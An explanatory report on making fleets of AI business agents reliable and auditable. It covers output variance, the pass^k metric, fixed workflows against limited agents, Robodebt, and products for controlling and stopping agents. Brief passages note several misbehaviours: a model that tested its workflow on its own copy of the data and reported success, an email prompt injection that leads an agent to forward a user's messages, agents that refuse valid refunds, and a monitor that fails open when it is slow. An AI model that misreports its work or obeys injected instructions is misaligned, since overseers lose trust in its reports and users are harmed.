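# Reliability and auditability of large fleets of AI agents in business-critical work

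## What an agent fleet is and how its reliability is measured

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model chooses its own next steps and carries them out through software tools. A fleet is many agents working for one organisation at the same time, some of which pass work to each other. Companies are starting to give fleets work that clerks and rule-based software used to do, such as paying refunds, handling insurance claims, preparing loans and changing orders. An agent's output is often an action that affects a customer, such as a payment. The difficulty is that the same agent can act differently when given the same case again.

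### One refund, step by step

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists three parts of an agent: a model, a set of tools (functions that read or change other systems) and written instructions. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from start to finish. Software gives the model the task, carries out any tool call the model writes, adds the result to the model's input and calls the model again. This loop continues until the model gives a final answer, an error occurs or the run reaches a maximum number of turns.

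Suppose a customer writes to a shop asking to return a water bottle that cost $54.04. The order and tools come from a task in τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service cases. The agent's software gives the model the message, the shop's returns policy and a list of tools. The model first outputs a request to look up the account. The lookup tool returns the order record, with the item, price and delivery status.

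Next the model applies the shop's policy, which allows returns only for delivered orders, limits each order to one return and requires the customer's confirmation first. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates a shop and an airline in which the tools enforce some of the rules. For example, a tool returns an error if the payment method is missing from the customer's profile. Other rules exist only as text, and only the model's reading of that text can prevent a wrong action. If the model finds that the policy allows the return, it asks the customer to confirm and then writes a call to the returns tool with the order number, item number and payment method. The tool changes the database, the agent tells the customer, and the run ends. At any point the model could instead have handed the case to a person, which is called an escalation. The trace of the run is the recorded sequence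 of inputs, messages, tool calls and outputs.

A fixed workflow, a process whose steps and rules people write in advance, would handle the same return without any of these choices. The customer fills in a form, the code checks the delivery status and looks for an earlier return, and the shop refunds the customer or refuses. The workflow runs the same way on the same inputs, so if it makes a mistake, it will repeat that mistake every time. It also can't handle a customer who describes the problem in a long, unstructured message and wants an exchange as well.

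Anthropic's *Building effective agents* makes nearly the same distinction. Workflows follow code paths predefined by developers, while agents direct their own process and choice of tools. But Anthropic's workflows may call a language model at set points, and those that do are not strictly fixed, because a model that sorts incoming messages can sort the same message differently on different runs. Anthropic says workflows are predictable and consistent on well-defined tasks, and warns that agents cost more and can compound their errors. OpenAI names refund approval as a good job for an agent because it involves judgement and exceptions, and adds that a deterministic solution may be enough for tasks without such features.

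### How agents hand work to each other

In a fleet, one agent often reads the customer's message and another pays the refund. OpenAI's developer documentation, *Orchestration and handoffs*, describes two arrangements. In a handoff, a triage agent reads the message and transfers the case to a billing or refund agent, which takes over the conversation and answers the customer. In the other arrangement, a manager agent calls specialists as tools, for example to summarise a long complaint, but keeps the conversation and answers the customer itself.

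Either way, the refund depends on more than one model's choices. If the triage agent misclassifies the request as a billing question, the refund agent never receives it. A handoff can also filter the conversation, so that the second agent receives only part of it. OpenAI advises developers to start with one agent and add specialists only when a branch of the work needs different instructions, tools or policy.

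Lorica (2026), in *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments*, reports that DBS Bank uses chains of 70 to 80 specialised agents to help prepare credit memos, with people responsible for the final analysis. Lorica cautions that most published results on such deployments come from vendors or the companies using the agents. Finding out whether agents in a chain catch each other's errors or spread them requires experiments.

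### Why the same case can end differently

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word (providers usually bill by the token as well). Before each token the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random in proportion to them. This draw is sampling. If z_i is the score of token i, its probability is

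p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T is the temperature, a setting that the operator chooses. A high temperature evens out the probabilities and a low one concentrates them on the top-scoring token.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, illustrate this with a refund agent that has four possible next actions. With made-up scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 and a temperature of 1, the agent has a 63.7% chance of looking up the order, 20.2% of escalating the case, 14.2% of asking a clarifying question and 1.9% of denying the request. Two runs on an identical message would begin with different actions 53% of the time. A real model may well favor one action far more strongly when the request is plain, but any action with a positive probability will eventually occur if enough customers write in.

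A single different token can change the rest of a run because it becomes part of the input for everything that follows. One run might look up the order, find it eligible and pay, while another puts the customer in a queue for a person. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of software-repair agents and found that repeated runs of a task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, found that 60% of first divergences occurred in the first two steps. Many divergences are harmless because the decision is the same, as when two runs politely refuse a request in different words.

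A model's output often varies between runs even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the top-scoring token instead of sampling at random. This happens because computers store each number to a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change the result: (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes out as 0.1. A shared server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. The model's scores can therefore shift slightly depending on how busy the server is. If the two leading tokens are nearly tied, the shift can change which one the software picks.

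In its September 2025 essay *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the company Thinking Machines reported asking one model for a text about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City".

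Such swaps are rare at any one token but common over a whole answer. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared small models running alone with the same models running in a batch of 32. In one test, the leading token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps (0.19%), and every change fell among the 4.3% of steps where the top two tokens were closest. Yet when a model wrote out solutions to school mathematics problems, 53.8% of the solutions differed somewhere between the two conditions. The effect also varies unevenly with batch size. In an experiment in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a fixed prompt gave a different answer from token 58 onwards in a batch of eight, but the original answer in batches of 32 and 128. A company's tests of its agent at one level of load may therefore not predict the agent's answers at another.

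Engineers can remove this numerical variation by using more time or computing resources. When Thinking Machines forced the chip to add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 Feynman texts came out identical, but in a separate speed test the time to serve 1,000 requests rose from 26 seconds to 42. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty saw no swaps with 32-bit numbers, which take about twice the memory and computation of the usual 16-bit ones. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports nearly the same result across 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. Whoever runs the server chooses these settings, so a company that rents its model from a provider usually cannot control them.

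Setting the temperature to zero can reduce the number of tasks a model solves. One of the models that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature zero, though another showed no significant difference. Model settings also can't prevent other sources of variation between runs. An order record may change, a tool may time out, a search may return a different page of the policy, or the provider may update the model. Changing records affect a fixed workflow too, but it gives the same answer when the records are the same.

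### pass@k and pass^k

Because the result of one run is a poor guide to the next, testers run each task several times. The measure pass@k is the share of tasks that an agent solves in at least one of k runs, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the share that it solves in all k runs. pass@k suits programming, where automatic tests can pick the one working attempt out of ten. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for work such as handling refunds, where each customer gets one run and the company cannot discard the bad ones. It is still used for customer-service agents, for instance in *CAST* (2026), a paper on training them.

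An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a pass^3 of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, so at least one of three runs fails on more than a quarter of tasks. Its pass@3 is 1 − 0.1³, or 99.9%. For an agent that always solves nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth, both measures are 90%.

| | Average success | pass@3 | pass^3 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 90% | 99.9% | 73% | 43% |
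| Always right on nine tasks in ten, never on the tenth | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Both agents have the same average score, but a company can learn which cases the second one fails and send them to people. It can't do this with the first, whose failures may affect any customer. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) object to relying on average success for this reason, and they treat consistency as separate from accuracy. Consistency is how closely repeated runs of the same task match in result, path and cost, so an agent can be perfectly consistent on a task it always fails.

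Real agents fall between the two rows of the table. Bjarnason and colleagues tested one agent that had an average success rate of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If every task had been equally hard for it, its pass@5 would have been about 88% and its pass^5 about 0.5%. So the agent must have solved some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever.

To estimate pass^k for a task, testers run it n times, count c successes, and calculate the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. This share is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With nine successes in ten runs and k = 3, 84 of the 120 possible groups contain only successes, so the estimate is 70%. The agent's score is the average of these estimates over all tasks.

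The 73% and the formula both depend on the assumption that errors are independent, meaning that a failure in one run does not change the chance of failure in the next run of the same task. This is reasonable in a simulation that starts every run from the same database. It is a weaker assumption in a company, where all of an afternoon's runs may use the same faulty policy document or slow server and so tend to fail together.

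A score is also only as reliable as the check used to produce it. τ-bench counts a run as successful if the database ends in the right state and the agent's replies contain the required information. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could pass this check even if it processed a return without the customer's confirmation, which the shop's policy requires.

### How errors compound

The same multiplication applies within a single run. If a task takes 20 steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, the whole run succeeds with probability 0.99^20, or about 82%. If each credit memo needed correct work from 70 agents in a chain, and each agent was right 99% of the time, about half the memos would contain an error.

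This calculation again assumes that errors are independent, though the assumption matters less here than one might expect. However the errors at the 20 steps are related, the chance of a clean run lies between 80% (if no two errors ever fall in the same run) and 99% (if they always fall together), so 82% is near the low end. The assumption that every error is fatal is more questionable. An agent that types a wrong order number gets an error message and can try again, so a run with a bad step may still end well. Other errors, such as a refund paid to the wrong card, are harder to correct.

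### A fleet making 500,000 decisions a day

Even a low error rate produces many wrong decisions in a large fleet. If a company has 10,000 agents that each make 50 decisions a day, they make 500,000 decisions daily. An error rate of 0.1% would mean 500 wrong decisions a day, or 182,500 a year, and a rate of 1% would mean 5,000 a day. In *New Paper*, an essay on their research, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan judge that agents acting alone where the stakes are high would need to be between 99.9% and 99.999% accurate before reliability stopped being an issue. For this fleet, that means between 500 and five wrong decisions a day. If each decision takes 20 steps and an error in any step makes the decision wrong, even 99.9% accuracy allows only about one error in 20,000 steps.

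The number of errors on a given day can be far from the average of 500. If errors were independent, the count would stay between roughly 450 and 550 on nearly every day of the year, and the company could staff a complaints desk to match. But the agents in a fleet may well run on the same model with the same instructions, so their errors may not be independent. The same yearly total could come from 364 days without errors and one day on which a bad update caused 182,500 wrong decisions.

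### Auditability, and three positions on trust

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes auditability, auditing and accountability, which people often confuse. A system is auditable if it keeps enough trustworthy evidence to reconstruct what happened and who or what was responsible. Auditing is reconstructing events from that evidence and checking them against policy. The goal is accountability, which means that an auditor can establish whether the system complied and assign responsibility if it did not. A fleet that makes few mistakes can still be impossible to audit, for example if its records show that an agent paid a refund but omit the amount.

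People hold three main positions on whether a company should trust an agent fleet with important business decisions. Supporters of fixed workflows would use AI to design and improve the rules, but leave daily decisions to ordinary software that runs the same way each time. Supporters of limited agents would give each agent a narrow job with firm limits on what it can do, and give it more freedom as its record improves. Supporters of proof before deployment would keep agents away from consequential decisions until repeated testing shows that they meet a reliability threshold set in advance.

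## The case for fixed workflows designed with AI

The best-known supporter of fixed workflows is Alan Trefler, founder and chief executive of the American software company Pegasystems. In a June 2026 interview for Computer Weekly, *Pegasystems CEO and founder Alan Trefler on AI agent ‘madness’*, he said that big software suppliers expected companies to run thousands of agents, perhaps over 10,000, and called that philosophy "madness". Pegasystems sells workflow software and has introduced a flat fee per completed case, according to SiliconANGLE's *Pega expands AI platform with agent orchestration* (2026), so it gains if companies choose fixed workflows. Some evidence for them also comes from other sources.

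### Trefler's argument

When companies build fleets of agents, different teams write the prompts (text instructions) for different agents. Trefler (2025), in *PegaWorld 2025 Alan Trefler keynote*, mocked the idea that thousands of individually prompted agents would all do the same thing. If a bank's branch team tells its agent to be careful with irregular incomes, while the online team tells another agent to consider every source of income, a freelancer may get a different answer depending on where she applies. Giving every agent the same prompt wouldn't solve the problem, because sampling (the randomness in how a model picks its words) makes even identically prompted agents diverge.

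Customers then get unequal treatment. In his 2025 SiliconANGLE article *Why your agentic AI strategy is backwards (and how to fix it)*, Trefler imagines two mortgage applicants with similar finances. The agent approves one at a preferred rate and declines the other, and nobody at the bank knows why. This could be unlawful as well as unfair. In another of his examples, from Computer Weekly's *CIOs baffled by ‘buzzwords, hype and confusion’ around AI*, an agent learns that a business customer is richer or poorer than expected and changes the interest rate, whether or not lending rules allow it. The bank could then break the law without anyone there deciding to. It would also pay for the agent's reasoning in every case, because the agent works out each step afresh, even after many similar cases.

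These cases are all hypothetical, and Trefler gives no figures for how often they happen. His main demonstration in the keynote was a chess puzzle. GPT-4o, which newer models have long since replaced, kept proposing illegal moves, while the chess program Stockfish solved the puzzle in under a second. Better models weaken that demonstration, but the argument still applies, because an agent that is right 99.9% of the time still gives some customers a different answer from others in the same position.

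### Reasoning at design time

Trefler (2025), in *When the power of AI agents embraces the predictability of workflows*, proposes that the model do its reasoning at design time, when the company is planning its process, instead of at run time, when a customer is waiting. Blueprint, the Pegasystems design tool, drafts a workflow from a company's manuals, other documents and videos of staff at work. People correct and approve the draft, and ordinary software then runs it the same way each time. At run time, in Trefler's account, a language model only matches the customer's request to an approved workflow and collects the information it requires. For employee pay claims, Trefler suggests about 30 workflows to cover the main variations.

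The rules for a decision can go in a table written in Decision Model and Notation (DMN), a standard from the Object Management Group, an industry consortium. According to *DMN-Guided Prompting* (2025), DMN separates decision logic from the order of steps in the process, in a form that both business staff and programmers can read. Software can execute the table directly. Porcelli (2026), in *Decision Models in Agentic Architectures*, recommends combining DMN with agents so that business leaders own the decision logic and engineers look after the system around it.

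Here is a small table for personal loans, with invented limits:

| Monthly debt payments as a share of income | Missed payments in the past year | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 35% | None | Approve |
| Up to 35% | One or more | Send to a loan officer |
| Over 35% and up to 45% | Any number | Send to a loan officer |
| Over 45% | Any number | Decline |

At design time, a model drafts these rows from the bank's lending policy and the relevant law. A credit officer and a lawyer correct them, test them on past applications and approve a numbered version. Software can check the rows for gaps and overlaps. DMN's default setting allows at most one row to match any applicant.

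Someone writes to the bank asking to borrow money for a new roof. The language model selects the personal loan workflow and requests the applicant's income, which the message omitted. The applicant replies that it is $3,400 a month. Fixed code handles every step after that. It retrieves the credit record, adds the new loan's $300 monthly payment to the $800 of existing payments, and divides the total by income to get 32%. The record shows no missed payments, so the bank approves the loan. Any other applicant with the same figures gets the same result, however they phrased the request.

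The model can still make mistakes at the start of this process. It might choose the wrong workflow, or misread an income of $2,400 as $4,200. That misreading would lower the applicant's debt-to-income ratio from 46% to 26% and turn a refusal into an approval. A check against payroll records would catch the error, but only if the workflow includes one.

*Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes nearly the same design for a health insurer. A model extracts four facts from a patient's chart, and fixed code approves or denies the treatment under written coverage rules. If a blood-sugar value is implausible, the code sends the case to a person. The paper acknowledges that checking the format of extracted data can't detect a wrong value that looks reasonable.

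### Tests of the design

Pegasystems' success stories provide little evidence about how fixed workflows compare with agents. Computer Weekly reports that the insurer MetLife used Pegasystems software to cut the time to issue a policy in Mexico from 45–60 days to 30–40 days. But this compares a new workflow with an older process, and MetLife might have saved as much time with an agent.

Trooskens and colleagues made the more useful comparison, using 400 tasks that required choosing a software function and filling in its inputs. They compared a model that answered each request afresh with code that a model wrote once and ordinary software then ran. The code gave the same output every time, while the model at temperature zero did so 95% of the time. The model failed to write correct code for 16 of the tasks, and tests against known correct answers caught all 16 before deployment. A company would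 have to supply such answers for its own work, which takes effort but is a familiar part of software testing.

In *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution*, García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) started from an agent's traces instead of a written specification. A model read the traces of successful runs on three everyday jobs, such as moving a phone alarm, and wrote a workflow for each job. The workflows succeeded on all 30 new cases and the agent on 29, and the median workflow run cost about a hundredth as much. One workflow needed no model, and the other two called a model only to choose from a closed list, such as which musical genre the user meant.

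The new cases contained different data, but every instruction in them had already appeared in the traces, so the experiment did not test unfamiliar requests. Thirty successes out of 30 are also compatible with a true success rate of 90%. At that rate, a fleet making 500,000 decisions a day would make 50,000 errors. In an earlier attempt that went wrong, the model built its own copy of the data, ran its workflow on the copy and reported that the workflow was correct. Whoever approves an AI-drafted workflow therefore needs tests that the drafting model did not write.

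### A shared store of workflows

*Engineering Robustness into Personal Agents with the AI Workflow Store* (Geambasu, Raykova and colleagues, 2026) proposes extending the idea to agents that work for individuals. It argues that agents that plan and act within seconds skip the design work, security testing and gradual release that made ordinary software fairly dependable.

Their example is the request "Book the Airbnb hotel that Bob recommended in his recent email." An agent searching the inbox might open a malicious email containing hidden instructions and forward the user's messages to an attacker. Engineers with more time might choose a different design, such as a booking button beside any email that recommends a place on a trusted site. At worst, a malicious email could then produce a misplaced link.

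In the proposed store, a team of AI agents would design, test and maintain fixed workflows, and human experts would review them at important points. A user's own agent would mostly pick workflows from the store. Careful engineering is too expensive for a single request, but thousands of users could share the cost of one workflow.

The difficult case is a request that matches no workflow in the store. The user's agent can refuse, wait for a new workflow, or improvise now and use the new workflow next time. Improvising brings back the original risk. Letting the agent chain several workflows makes the system more flexible, but that particular chain may be untested. Geambasu and colleagues present all this as a vision and report no experiments. The vision depends on the hypotheses that AI-run engineering can produce more reliable workflows and that enough people will want the same ones.

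### Which work needs fixed workflows

Neil Ward-Dutton, an analyst at the research firm IDC, told Computer Weekly that Trefler is right about high-volume, business-critical work, such as checking whether people are eligible to claim on their insurance. He thinks replacing those workflows with a fleet of agents would be a disaster. He disagrees about less critical work and would let fleets build marketing campaigns, translate advertising copy or check that an online catalogue is up to date. He adds that Trefler's rivals are less reckless than the word "madness" suggests, since suppliers such as Microsoft and Salesforce also combine agents with fixed rules.

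This division seems sensible. An editor can fix a clumsy translation before it does any harm, while an insurer that wrongly refuses a claim may leave someone without money for months. High-volume regulated work also suits fixed workflows because the same cases recur often enough to justify careful design, and laws and contracts already spell out many of the rules.

### Unusual cases

Written rules cover only the cases their writers foresaw. Pega (2026), in slides promoting its own agents, calls traditional rule-following automation "Predictable. Brittle". Trooskens and colleagues tested such rules on 5,680 invoices, many of them badly scanned, from hundreds of vendors. Fixed text-matching rules extracted 20.3% of the key fields correctly, while a model reading each invoice extracted 80.0%. A fixed process that used a model only to read the invoices also reached 80.0%, so messy documents are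 a poor reason to let an agent run the whole process.

Unusual circumstances are harder to deal with than unusual wording, but supporters of fixed workflows can reply that unusual circumstances run out sooner than one might expect. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) reports that an agent doing a bounded job, such as telephone support, keeps meeting the same decisions and eventually stops meeting new ones, apart from differences in wording.

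*Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) describes a system at Microsoft that applies this idea to faults in a cloud network. Agents investigate new kinds of fault. After at least ten successful runs, nearly all with the same sequence of actions, the system turns the method into a hybrid workflow that calls a model only at set steps. After 50 more successes and a human review, the workflow can become fully fixed. Within eight months, fixed workflows handled about 45% of runs and hybrids 30%. The other 25% still needed an agent, even though faults in this field recur often. A company that wants no agents deciding at run time would have to send those runs to people.

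One of Malik's fixed workflows broke when an update changed the format of a command's output. The system detected the failure and reverted to the hybrid version until the workflow had proved reliable again. An unusual case that causes no visible failure is more dangerous. The loan table above will accept a fruit picker who earns a year's income in five months, because dividing by twelve produces a valid monthly figure. The Australian government averaged income in a similar way for hundreds of thousands of people.

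### One rule, wrong for everyone

From July 2015 to November 2019, Australia ran an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover suspected overpayments of welfare. The Federal Court judgment *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026) explains how it worked. The scheme took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported at the time. If the figures differed, the person had to explain why. Those who did not give enough information received a debt.

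Suppose someone earned A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, lost the job, and correctly reported no income for the next 13 while receiving benefits. Averaging gives A$500 for every fortnight. The scheme would therefore treat the person as having failed to report income while unemployed and having been overpaid.

The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) states that this flaw should have been obvious, since many people on benefits have casual or intermittent work. The government admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts based on averaging alone. It had unlawfully demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million. Beach refers to many documented deaths linked to the debts. The New Daily (2026) puts the cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

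Robodebt involved no language model, and it had much of what Trefler asks for, because people settled the rule in advance and software applied it uniformly. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes a royal commission as calling the automation "extremely rigid". People with the same records could expect the same treatment, but that treatment was unlawful.

Human approval is the main safeguard in Trefler's proposal, and in this case it failed for four years, despite legal advice and repeated tribunal decisions against averaging. Trefler could answer that the mistake was made at design time, where a competent review would have caught it, but faster drafting may make approval harder. His company says Blueprint can do in a morning what once took its staff a week or two, and reviewers may not speed up as much.

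People can trace and undo a uniform error. Every unlawful debt came from the same calculation, so the government could identify the debts as a group, cancel them and return the money. By the 2021 settlement it had refunded A$707.9 million. The commission wanted the government to open its business rules and algorithms to independent experts, which is much easier when a written rule determines the decision.

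Suppose 2% of the 500,000 daily decisions, or 10,000, are wrong. If a faulty row in a table causes the errors, they affect the same kind of customer every time, and applying again won't help, but one well-investigated complaint can expose them all. If an agent's random variation causes them, a second application may succeed, but the company has to find each error separately. Agents that share a model can also all make the same mistake, and then there may be no written rule to inspect. The advantage of a fixed rule therefore depends on someone acting on the complaint. Robodebt was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to a summary of the Royal Commission's report, but the government kept it running for almost three more years.

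## The case for agents with limited jobs and growing freedom

Supporters of limited agents think agents with narrow jobs and few powers can already decide the cases that written rules don't cover. The best-known supporters sell agents or the software that supervises them, so most of the evidence for this position comes from vendors.

### How an agent could earn more freedom

Salesforce's *The “Intern” in the Machine* compares an agent to a college intern, who starts with a script and gets more room for judgement after proving reliable. Suppose a shop lets a new refund agent look up orders and pay refunds of up to $50 to the original card. The agent has no tool for changing a customer's bank details, so it can't change them even if it reasons badly. Staff decide on larger refunds and check a random sample of the agent's decisions. If they check 3,000 and find no mistakes, the true error rate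 is probably below 0.1%, since an agent with that error rate would have only a 5% chance of making no mistakes in 3,000 independent cases. The shop could then raise the limit to $200.

This plan doesn't require the agent to be right every time, and the human clerk who would often do the job instead makes mistakes too. The limit caps the loss from each wrong payment while the shop learns how often the agent is wrong. Real customers also raise problems that testers would never think of.

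Each increase in an agent's refund limit needs fresh evidence. In a fleet making 500,000 decisions a day, an error rate of 0.1% could cost up to $25,000 a day in wrong refunds with a $50 limit, and up to $100,000 with a $200 limit. A clean record on small refunds may not predict how well an agent handles large ones, which are more attractive to fraudsters. The limit also doesn't protect customers whose valid claims the agent refuses.

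A good record can even justify less freedom. Malik's network system at Microsoft, for example, turned proven methods into fixed workflows. If an agent always handles late deliveries the same way, the company gains little by letting it do something else. The case for more freedom is therefore strongest where the right action depends on circumstances that nobody can list in advance.

### OpenAI Presence

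In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) introduced Presence, a service that builds and runs agents for large companies along these lines. Engineers from OpenAI or a partner firm set up each deployment with the customer. They begin with one job, such as resolving billing issues, and give the agent only the knowledge and system access that job requires. A billing agent might be able to read invoices and issue credits but not open personnel files.

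The company then sets policies for what the agent may do alone, what needs approval and when a person should take over. Before launch, teams test the agent in simulated conversations that include common, unusual and risky requests. Automatic graders, often language models, check whether the agent reached the right outcome, followed policy, used its tools correctly and escalated when it should have. To test a new refund policy, for example, a team could simulate a caller who cancels one day after the deadline and demands a refund anyway.

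OpenAI's help pages add a security, privacy and legal review before launch, a gradual rollout and a way to restore an earlier version. Once the agent is live, guardrails can take effect when a conversation goes beyond the company's limits, and the agent passes some cases to people. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, investigates live sessions and escalations and proposes changes. People test each proposed change against the version in use, then decide whether to approve it.

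OpenAI runs its own English-language phone support on Presence. The agent verifies callers, checks their accounts and takes approved actions. OpenAI reports that the agent resolves 75% of inbound issues without a person, and that changes proposed by Codex cut escalations by 15 percentage points in ten days. These are the only performance figures in the announcement. The outside companies it names, including the bank BBVA, were still exploring or testing the product.

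The ten-day improvement also shows a weakness in the comparison with interns. An intern who has done well for a month is still the same person the next day, but an agent may have new instructions or a new model, so its record partly reflects an earlier version. Testing each change before release reduces this problem if the tests cover whatever the change broke.

### Salesforce's turn to Agent Script

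Salesforce, an American supplier of sales and customer-service software, began with freer agents and then restricted them. In the older version of Agentforce, its platform for building agents, the model chose every action during the conversation. Shrivastava (2026) explains in *Intro to Agent Script Language Fundamentals* that developers could tell the model to check a customer's identity before sharing order details, but couldn't guarantee that it would always check first.

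In October 2025 Salesforce presented Agent Script, a programming language that sets some of an agent's steps in advance. Nancy Xu, who leads work on Agentforce, argued in Tech Brew's *How Salesforce is trying to get companies to trust agents* that an agent that talks sensibly but skips identity checks is useless at scale. At the time, 12,000 of Salesforce's more than 150,000 customers used Agentforce.

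The Information reported that Salesforce executives were also telling customers that Agentforce sometimes worked better when it relied less on large language models (LLMs). "We all had more confidence in LLMs a year ago," said Sanjna Parulekar, a senior vice-president. According to The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models*, her main reasons were the models' randomness and their tendency to ignore specific instructions. A third problem was drift, in which an agent strays from its task. Salesforce had built an agent to quiz its own sales staff on new products. After reading a new document, the agent might stop asking about the products' main benefits and keep asking about a small technical detail from a 50-page paper. A spokesperson denied that the company was backing away from language models and said it was using them more deliberately.

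Agent Script has two kinds of instruction. Salesforce's *Agent Script Language Characteristics* explains that logic instructions run as ordinary code, the same way every time, while prompt instructions are text for the model to interpret. Salesforce illustrates the division with a bank transfer:

| Stage | Fixed in the script | Left to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Details | Check that both accounts and an amount above zero are present | Ask the customer for anything missing |
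| Limit | Compare the amount with the transfer limit | Discuss the options if the amount is too high |
| Balance | Fetch the balance and calculate any shortfall | Explain the problem to the customer |
| Transfer | Make the transfer tool available and supply the accounts and amount | Call the tool |

The script starts with a variable called validation_passed set to false. While it is false, the software leaves the transfer tool off the list it gives the model, so a customer cannot persuade the model to use it. When every check succeeds, the script sets the variable to true and the software adds the tool to the list.

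This is much firmer than a written instruction, but developers can still get it wrong. Salesforce warns them never to let the model set such a variable, because the lock would then be as unpredictable as the model. They must also close the lock after use, or the model may call the same tool repeatedly. In the example, the agent offers to split an amount over the limit into several transfers, so a bank that wanted to cap the total would need another rule.

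These locks prevent forbidden actions and apply equally to every customer, but they don't make the model's remaining choices correct. For example, an agent that wrongly tells a customer that a purchase is too old to return never calls the locked tool, so the lock can't catch the error.

Salesforce now advises developers to write a decision as code whenever they can. This is close to Trefler's position, although Trefler would leave the model even less to do. Kharrat, a director of product management at Salesforce, describes six levels of control, from an agent that chooses its actions without instructions up to one governed by Agent Script. A company could give a proven agent more freedom by moving it down these levels one at a time, although Salesforce has so far mostly added controls.

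### The rule against naming other companies' products

Salesforce also found that one of its rules was too strict. It had told its customer-service agent to be helpful, and the agent began recommending competitors' software to Salesforce's customers. Salesforce then added the rule "Never mention another company's product." This stopped the recommendations but made the agent useless to the many customers who wanted to connect Salesforce to software they already owned. The company replaced the rule with a broader instruction to serve the customer's interests while remembering that it represents Salesforce. By the company's account, the agent could then help with other products without promoting them.

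The case is good evidence that a rule can prevent one error but cause another. Listing every legitimate reason to mention a competitor would be hard, whereas a model can usually tell a question about connecting two products from a request for an alternative. But a supporter of fixed workflows could reply that the rule was a bad one, and that an exception for integration questions might have been enough. Salesforce gives no error rates for the three versions.

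The stakes were also low. Salesforce found both problems by watching the agent talk to real customers, and it recommends testing and adjusting agents in live use. An unwanted software recommendation does little harm, but a lender that tested loan instructions on real customers would be experimenting with their finances. Salesforce says fixed guardrails should keep any mistakes within an acceptable range, but a company can more easily limit the size of a refund than ensure that a refusal is fair.

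### Control towers

A company with thousands of agents also needs to know which ones it has, who is responsible for them and how to switch them off. Suppliers sell "control towers" for this purpose. Microsoft (2026) put Agent 365 on general sale in May. ServiceNow, which makes software for managing companies' internal work, sells AI Control Tower.

Both products keep a register of agents. According to Microsoft's documentation, administrators can see how many agents their company has, how heavily people use them, and which have security risks, errors in their conversations or no owner. Rules can automatically flag an agent without an owner or block a risky one. The register is valuable because nobody can supervise an agent they don't know about. But these checks can miss an agent that politely refuses a valid refund. ServiceNow's *AI Control Tower release notes* describe automated scoring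 of the quality and safety of agents' conversations, which could catch such a case if the scores are accurate.

Stopping an agent can be harder than it looks. Microsoft has two controls, Block and Stop, for agents built with Foundry, its platform for developers. Block hides the agent from users in Teams and Copilot, two of Microsoft's workplace products, but the agent keeps working everywhere else. A blocked refund agent that was also connected to the company's website could keep issuing refunds there. Stop shuts the agent down on every channel, but it works only for agents that developers have published as applications. For other Foundry agents, the documentation lists deletion, which is permanent.

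A control tower may also have little power over agents that run on another supplier's system. At launch, Agent 365 could discover and list agents on Amazon's and Google's clouds but could not yet start, stop or delete them, according to *Microsoft Agent 365, now generally available, expands capabilities and integrations*, the announcement as reprinted by WWT, a partner.

Some tools check an action before it happens. In September 2025 Microsoft released a preview feature for Copilot Studio, another of its tools for building agents, that sends an agent's planned actions to a separate monitoring system, which can block them. If the monitor doesn't reply within one second, the agent goes ahead. This keeps customers from waiting, but it also means that a slow or broken monitor lets every action through. When the monitor is Microsoft's own Defender, Microsoft says that it blocks an action if the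 prompt looks suspicious. This defends against attackers, but it would not catch an agent misjudging an honest customer's claim.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Your company's AI could delete everything in 9 seconds*, reported in May that ServiceNow wanted to be "the kill switch" for AI. The company demonstrated the switch at a conference that month. In a later post on its community site, however, it told worried customers to expect the switch in another month or two and listed manual ways to stop an agent in the meantime.

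According to the current release notes, the switch can deactivate ServiceNow's own agents and those on two Amazon services, with limited support for Google's. Microsoft's agents are not listed, although the control tower can discover them. Agents registered as "unmanaged" get none of the governance features. In September ServiceNow added a first version of a system that can block or stop a single session, an agent, every agent using a given model, or everything at once. It can also act automatically when a chosen type of threat passes a set threshold, but only at the points where the company has connected it.

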